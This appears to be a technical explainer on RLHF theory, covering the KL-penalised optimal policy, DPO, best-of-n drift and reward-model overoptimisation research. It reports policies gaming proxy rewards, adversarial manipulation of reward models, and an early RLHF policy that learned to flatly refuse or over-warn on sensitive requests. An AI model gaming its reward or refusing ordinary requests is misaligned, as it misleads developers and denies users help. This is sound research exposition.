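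$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the score in terms of the new policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this in place of the score in $J$ makes the reference policy cancel:

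$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta=1$, the multipliers are $e^0=1$, $e^1=2.72$ and $e^3=20.1$. Multiplying the probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, which add up to 2.38, so C's new probability is 1.00/2.38, or about 0.42.

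| Policy | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 3) | Average score | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best at β = 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Best at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Best at β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

At $\beta=1$, the best policy still gives the worst answer 29% of the time. Always giving C would raise the average score to 3, but subtracting the 3.00 nats of drift would leave a total of about zero. The total is 0.40 for the unchanged reference policy and 0.87 for the policy in the table.

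The multiplication also means that an answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its score. A rare answer can become common only if it scores much higher than the alternatives. At $\beta=1$, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million must score about 14 points higher to become as likely as one that the reference policy gives nearly every time.

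### Score scale as a temperature

Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

The best policy depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the overall level of those scores, which comparisons leave arbitrary, doesn't affect it.

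The size of the gaps between scores does affect the policy. Scores enter the formula only as $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Doubling the scores to 0, 2 and 6 makes the best policy at $\beta=1$ give C 89% of the time instead of 42%, although the ranking of the answers stays the same. A reward model whose gaps are twice too large, perhaps from overfitting, makes the policy drift as if the developers had halved the penalty.

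Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r_1-r_2}$ is the odds that a rater prefers the first answer to the second, so at $\beta=1$ the best policy multiplies the reference odds by the raters' odds. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and 82% of raters prefer the first, the best policy gives the first 82% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, it squares the raters' odds and gives the first 95% of the time.

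Developers often set $\beta$ well below 1. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 1.5 multiplies the odds by 3.3 million. For long answers, this requires only a small change per token, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Making each token in a 200-token answer about 8% more likely has the same effect.

### The reference policy as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is the prior times the likelihood of the evidence, renormalised. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood, and the trained policy as an approximation to the posterior.

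The best policy is the reference policy conditioned on its answers passing a random filter. The filter accepts an answer scoring $r$ with probability $e^{(r-3)/\beta}$, where 3 is the highest score in the example. At $\beta=1$ it accepts A 5% of the time, B 14% and C always. Of the accepted answers, 42% are C, as in the table.

On this reading, the KL penalty serves as a precaution and also keeps the policy's probability spread over many answers. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which language models lost fluency and variety when trained to maximise reward. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for a task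 such as translation, where one might want only the best answer, because it also shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a KL penalty makes the text degenerate, and methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning get results comparable to those of RL with the penalty. This is a fair argument about the choice of objective, but it doesn't improve the target distribution. The target is a posterior that treats the reward model as evidence, so it inherits the reward model's errors, and Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given.

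The comparison with evidence is weakest for $\beta$, because developers choose its value, whereas in ordinary inference the strength of the evidence depends on how the data arose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this choice as setting the strength of the update, which is modest under a strong penalty and is equivalent to treating the evidence as certain under a very weak one. Halving $\beta$ amounts to counting the same evidence twice, which Bayes' rule does not justify.

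The formula also describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but real training stops earlier. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, penalizing drift explicitly often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a set distance. In one experiment it cites, the policy trained with the penalty earned more proxy reward for the same drift but no more true reward. The penalty may have little effect partly because PPO already limits each update. A policy stopped partway need not match the posterior for any value of $\beta$.

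Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian account does not explain why the average score rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues had found. The formula provides part of an explanation. If the reference policy's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the best policy's average score exceeds the reference policy's by exactly $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, whatever the value of $\beta$. But this result compares finished policies at different penalties, whereas Bai and colleagues tracked policies during training.

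### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-$n$ sampling also produces a new distribution over answers, so its drift can go on the same scale. Researchers usually use this formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\approx\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score and writing an answer's position as $u$, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of $n$ draws lands at $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so selection makes an answer there $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. The logarithm of this factor is $\log n+(n-1)\log u$, and the KL divergence is its average over best-of-$n$ draws. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over those draws, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

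For $n=16$, it gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The drift grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 nats at $n=1{,}000$.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The drift can't exceed 0.69 nats, the value when the better answer is always selected, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when every answer is so unlikely that $n$ draws almost never repeat one. That is usually true of long replies, but not of short answers or of a policy that nearly always produces the same answer.

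In the three-answer example, best-of-16 gives C 56% of the time and B 44%. The true drift is 1.58 nats, so the formula overstates it by 0.26. A graph that uses the formula to plot score against drift will therefore make best-of-$n$ look less efficient than it is. Best-of-16 scores 2.12 on average, compared with about 2.28 for the KL-penalised optimum at the same drift. No policy can score higher than that optimum at the same drift, but best-of-$n$ often comes close. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-$n$ answers can beat the reference policy's at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 94% for $n=16$.

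### Training the policy on comparisons directly

The rearranged formula from the derivation expresses a score as $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the best policy makes an answer, plus a constant for the prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this into a training method. They call the part without the constant the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

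At $\beta=1$, the best policy in the example has implicit rewards of −0.87 for A, 0.13 for B and 2.13 for C. These are the original scores of 0, 1 and 3, each lowered by $\log 2.38=0.87$.

The constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the awkward part, since computing it would mean adding up every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Substituting implicit rewards into the usual reward model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

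$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Training adjusts the policy itself to lower this loss, without a separate reward model or sampling. When training starts from the reference policy, both ratios are initially 1, and the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% for every pair. If, with $\beta=0.1$, training then makes the chosen answer 20 times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the ratios differ by a factor of 40, the gap in implicit reward is $0.1\times\log 40=0.37$, and the predicted probability is 59%.

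Each update raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, although both probabilities can fall. The update is stronger on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the change of variables loses no generality, because every reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs only by a constant for each prompt.

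"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. When the models summarized news articles without further training, DPO's summaries beat the articles' own 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

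### In what sense a policy is a reward model

The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". This is mathematically true of any language model that gives every answer some probability. Given a reference policy and a value for $\beta$, the language model is exactly optimal for its implicit reward function. This reward can rank answers, and researchers can test its accuracy as they would any reward model's.

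That fact holds however the model was produced, so it is not evidence that the network computes a score internally or that training gave it the goal of raising one. The implicit reward also depends on which reference policy the model is assumed to have started from, and changing that assumption can reverse the ranking of two answers. For example, the best policy at $\beta=1$ gives A 29.4% of the time and B 28.5%. Relative to the original reference policy, B has the higher implicit reward because its probability rose while A's fell. Relative to a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often, A has the higher implicit reward.

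A good implicit reward also doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly while the policy almost never produces a correct one. To score correct answers higher by $\delta$, the policy need not make them more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as they were at the start. If their starting probability is one in a billion, with $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, their final probability can still be as low as one in 45,000.

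Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the same model never produced a valid route when asked to generate one.

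### How well implicit rewards generalise

On natural language, implicit rewards usually do worse than separately trained reward models. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that trained both on the same comparisons, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, the separate model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

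The difference also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label fresh answers from a 2-billion-parameter policy, then ran DPO again on those labels. After two rounds, the policy trained with the separate reward model beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, after a correction for length. The policy trained with the implicit reward won 11.1% of the time, barely above the 10.1% from before the extra rounds.

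Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on specific words. A separate reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the answer. When an update raises the score of "I agree", it also raises the scores of other answers with similar hidden states, such as "That seems right to me", even if they share no words. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1. Making one word more likely takes probability from the other words that could appear there, including its synonyms. The update can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same thing.

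To test this, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written answers of each sort. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' preference on paraphrases.

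The effect is weaker with ordinary training data. These are average accuracies across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
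| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an exception that the theory allows but doesn't explain. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, implicit rewards beat separate reward models by 10 points. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite when they moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, but the task stayed the same in that case. Whether a separate reward model generalises better seems to depend on what changes between training and testing.

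Razin and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations, that implicit rewards do worse because they depend on partial answers or because they subtract the reference policy's log-probability. Their proof covers only one-token answers with fixed hidden states. The pattern also appeared in experiments that trained the whole network on answers of normal length, which makes their own explanation plausible. They expect other factors to contribute too.

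### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO leads to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO trains the policy towards a fixed gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

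As the policies drifted further from the reference, win rates rose and then fell. A curve that earlier work had fitted to ordinary RLHF also fitted these results well. With a weak penalty, many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model did worst. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. For a given model size, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy was almost useless for predicting the win rate, so a developer who watched only that accuracy would have missed the decline.

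Rafailov and colleagues propose that this happens because too many policies fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One rater chose the first over the second, another chose the second over the first, and nobody saw the third. If the reference policy gives the first two equally often, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. The loss is the same whether each gets half the probability or each gets almost nothing and the unseen answer gets the rest.

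This can happen because the loss depends on the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's. In the earlier calculation, that ratio grew by a factor of 40. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had become half as likely and the rejected one 80 times less likely, with the lost probability going to answers outside the dataset. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods made both answers less likely and moved substantial probability to unseen answers. A fall in the probability of chosen answers is not harmful in itself, since win rates in the summarisation runs improved at first as it fell.

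A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons would also have no data on the third answer. But ordinary RLHF samples from the policy as it trains and applies the KL penalty to those samples, so shifting probability to the third answer would lower the training objective unless the reward model happened to score that answer highly. DPO enforces the penalty only through the answers in its dataset.

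### Why a separate reward model might help

Developers can train a policy directly on human comparisons, or use the same comparisons to train a reward model and then train the policy against it. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and answers sampled from the policy add no human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two approaches produce the same policy if policies and reward models can express the same set of reward functions and both kinds of training find the exact optimum. In practice, though, training a reward model first usually produces a better policy.

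They reproduced the gap on Reddit summaries with unusually close controls. One route trained the policy directly on the human comparisons. The other trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both routes used the DPO loss, the same starting model and the same settings. GPT-4o preferred the second route's summaries by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used less data.

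Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- If extra samples make the policy easier to optimise, more prompts should help. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate.
- If reward models win because they can learn from more varied data, narrow data should remove the advantage. It did not: a reward model trained only on the starting model's own summaries could still improve a policy that DPO had already trained.
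- If the advantage comes from staying closer to the reference policy, it should disappear when both routes use the same penalty, and it survived.
- If reward models simply generalise better to new kinds of answers, they should differ from implicit rewards mainly on unfamiliar data. In fact they were also more accurate on familiar data, which leaves the cause unexplained.

They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. In a language model, the probability of the next token has to reflect how well all the possible continuations would turn out, while a reward model scores the finished text. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, they will need fewer comparisons to learn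 the reward model than to learn the policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all policies.

Two results support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, so judging summaries seems to be fairly simple. And when Swamy and colleagues asked for two-word summaries, which are as easy to generate as to judge, the advantage of the longer route shrank to at most about 1 percentage point.

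They also tried to make judging a summary as hard as generating one, by scoring summaries on their word overlap with a human-written reference that the reward model could not see. Again, the longer route gave no improvement. This second test is weaker, because a reward model would have had to memorise the references to predict these scores well, and a poor reward model would fail to help under nearly any of the explanations.

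Razin and colleagues object that if implicit rewards were less accurate because the policy must also learn to generate, the Hamiltonian cycle model should have been a poor judge, but it was excellent. They attribute the accuracy gap to dependence on particular words, though they accept that the difficulty of generating may still explain why the trained policies differ. The two-word result is consistent with this view because it concerns policies, and their theorem shows the accuracy gap even in one-token answers. But the Hamiltonian cycle task had clean labels and only one skill to learn, so it doesn't show that both kinds of reward model need the same number of human comparisons to learn to judge a summary.

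Swamy and colleagues also discount the value of sampling from the current policy, because the samples contain no new human judgements. Rafailov and colleagues' three-answer example suggests that sampling may still help. DPO does not determine the probability of unseen answers, but a reward model's guesses about them, even imperfect ones, can do so if they cover the answers the policy has started to give. This would work even if judging were as hard as generating, provided the guesses were better than chance.

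Swamy and colleagues' main results all come from one summarisation task, with Pythia models and GPT-4o as the judge. They did not test two predictions of their hypothesis that could distinguish it from the others. If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of a separate reward model should vanish with enough comparisons, and it should grow on tasks that require long-range planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents.

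## What happens when the score becomes the target

With or without a separate reward model, preference training makes high-scoring answers more common. Training this way is a harder test of the scores than predicting raters' choices on a fixed set of answers. Some of the highest-scoring answers score that high only because the reward model overrated them, and training makes those more common too.

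*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked the best of $n$ answers from a language model, and a reward model 500 times larger also scored the chosen answer.

| Answers to choose from | Winning answer | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
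| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small reward model scored the right answer highest when it had ten answers to choose from, but with 30 or more, it always scored a wrong answer higher. In this example, the small model's score is the *proxy reward*, the number that selection or training raises. The large model's score stands in for the *true reward*, which is what the developers want.

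### Why high scores disappoint

In the simplest case, the reward model's only flaw is random error. Suppose an answer's proxy reward is its true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If an answer scores 4, its true reward and error add up to 4. Because the two have the same distribution, each contributes half on average, so the answer's expected true reward is only 2.

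The error averages zero over all answers, but it averages 2 over the answers that score 4. For normal variables with any variances, Gao and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=c]=c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the true reward, $Z$ is the error and $c$ is the proxy reward, all measured from their averages. If the error's variance is a third of the true reward's, an answer that scores 4 is expected to be 3 better than average.

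In the equal-variance case, best-of-16 sampling raises the proxy reward by 2.50 on average and the true reward by 1.25. Selecting on the true reward would raise it by 1.77. With 1,000 answers, the proxy reward rises by 4.58 and the true reward by 2.29, compared with 3.24 when selecting on the true reward.

A developer who knows the variances can correct the forecast by halving every score. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest kind of proxy failure to overcome. But halving every score doesn't change how the answers rank, so the policy still gets only 71% of the improvement that perfect scores would give.

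In this case the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies true rewards and errors that are correlated and jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Each extra point of proxy reward then adds $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$ points of true reward. This slope is positive whenever the true reward varies more than the error, and it can be negative if the error varies more. The slope is the same at every score, so correlation alone can't make the true reward rise and then fall.

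### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is the popular form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about monetary policy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

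- *Regressional*: the proxy differs from the goal by some noise, so selecting on the proxy partly selects for noise. The normal example works this way, and so does choosing basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.
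- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- *Adversarial*: someone deliberately games the proxy. In RLHF, the policy itself would have to manipulate the reward model.

Gao and colleagues expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. That leaves extremal effects as the most likely cause of a fall in the true score in their experiments.

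### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking the true reward throughout training would take many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a *gold reward model*, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

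They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold score at each stage. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is *overoptimisation*. The gold score followed simple curves in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gain erodes (here $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty). Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

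| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance $d$ | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which all gains are lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats of drift, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion answers, so nobody would reach that point by accident. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, its gold score peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats and returns to its starting value at 148 nats.

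Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-$n$ formula, which they chose using data up to $n=1{,}000$, also predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every reward model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. The policy therefore didn't improve faster at first with a larger proxy, but it kept improving for longer.

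Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although the coefficients followed no simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Using four times as many different comparisons clearly improved the gold score, but going through the same 2,000 four times made no difference.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. The experiment covered only these two sizes.

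Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score. Plots of gold score against proxy score were much more similar for the two methods, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL divergence of 10 nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. These results contradict Lambert's claim in *Over Optimization* that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend heavily on training settings.

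"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets $\alpha$ as reflecting regressional effects and $\beta$ mostly extremal ones, since a larger reward model should score unfamiliar answers more accurately. This is plausible, but no experiment separated the two effects.

The biggest limitation is the gold reward model. Its scores are always consistent, whereas InstructGPT's raters often disagreed. Any bias it learned from those raters, such as a preference for long answers, counts as true reward. It also scored "a pothole" slightly above "a sponge". The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may share some mistakes, which the experiment can't detect. Policies trained on real human feedback could get worse sooner than these curves suggest.

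### Checking one reward model against another

Earlier in 2022, Bai and colleagues had studied the same problem using human comparisons. They split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored the policies' answers with the second, much as one tests an ordinary model on held-out data. The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

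The two reward models gave the policy very similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples the scores diverged, with the first model scoring the policy higher than the second. Policies trained against larger reward models were more robust.

The gap reveals only the errors that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on. Both halves came from the same raters, so if those raters liked flattery, both reward models would reward it and no gap would appear. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared failures make the test inconclusive. Even when it shows that some of a policy's improvement is false, the rest may not be real. When crowdworkers compared policies from different stages of training, their ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions.

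Overoptimisation was more obvious at an earlier stage of the project. Policies gave exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. For the harmlessness data, raters had picked the *more* harmful of two answers. The reward model had therefore learned much more about bad answers than about good replies to difficult requests, and policies could easily score well by flatly refusing.

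### Reward and the square root of drift

For much of training, these runs followed the square-root relation between proxy reward and KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain that when a policy shifts its probabilities slightly, its average reward changes in proportion to the shift, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift.

For example, suppose a policy chooses evenly between two answers whose scores differ by 1. Choosing the higher-scoring answer 55% of the time raises the average score by 0.05 and produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the original policy. Choosing it 60% of the time doubles the gain to 0.10 but quadruples the divergence to 0.020 nats.

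The argument assumes that the starting policy isn't already the best for this reward, because otherwise small changes would gain almost nothing. It also assumes that the changes stay small, which is plausible even after 20 nats of drift, because over a 200-token answer that is only 0.1 nats per token. Bai and colleagues conjecture that while the relation holds, training may mostly make existing behaviours more common, and that new skills may appear only after the relation breaks down.

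Developers can use the relation to estimate how much drift a given increase in score will require. It doesn't help them detect overoptimisation, because it describes the proxy reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept growing roughly in line with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ while the gold score fell.

### What newer experiments add

Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplied the missing rule for data. It used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward reached by optimizing against a proxy grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

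The explanation resembles the example with normal draws. In the theoretical model, $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers and none about the rest. The developer can at best pick the top answer among those, and the best of $2M$ normal draws improves only as $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The amount of drift worth allowing grows with $\log M$, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more drift.

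The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues only selected from or reweighted fixed sets of answers, and they leave policy training to future work.

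Generative reward models can be overoptimised too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. They used a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard, and computed each policy's rating from its wins in pairwise contests, as in chess. With one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with a version of the same judge that had not yet learned from any preferences was rated 542 at that step.

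Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding about reward model size. More surprisingly, judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, even though judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold standard more often at every size. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

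Overoptimisation also remains a problem with newer training algorithms. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a peak gold reward of 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a policy gradient method that uses the average score of a group of sampled answers as its baseline. Too much caution about the reward model can do more harm than good, since preparing for the worst plausible error reduced the peak to 0.79. Their own method, which limits how far the policy could fall short of the best policy for any plausible reward, reached 1.43.

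### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

How well a KL penalty can protect the true reward depends partly on how often the proxy reward has very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, $e^{-kt}$ with $k>0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

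A policy can behave almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally give an answer with an enormous score. Suppose an answer from the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. If the trained policy gives such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. Giving scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, either change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

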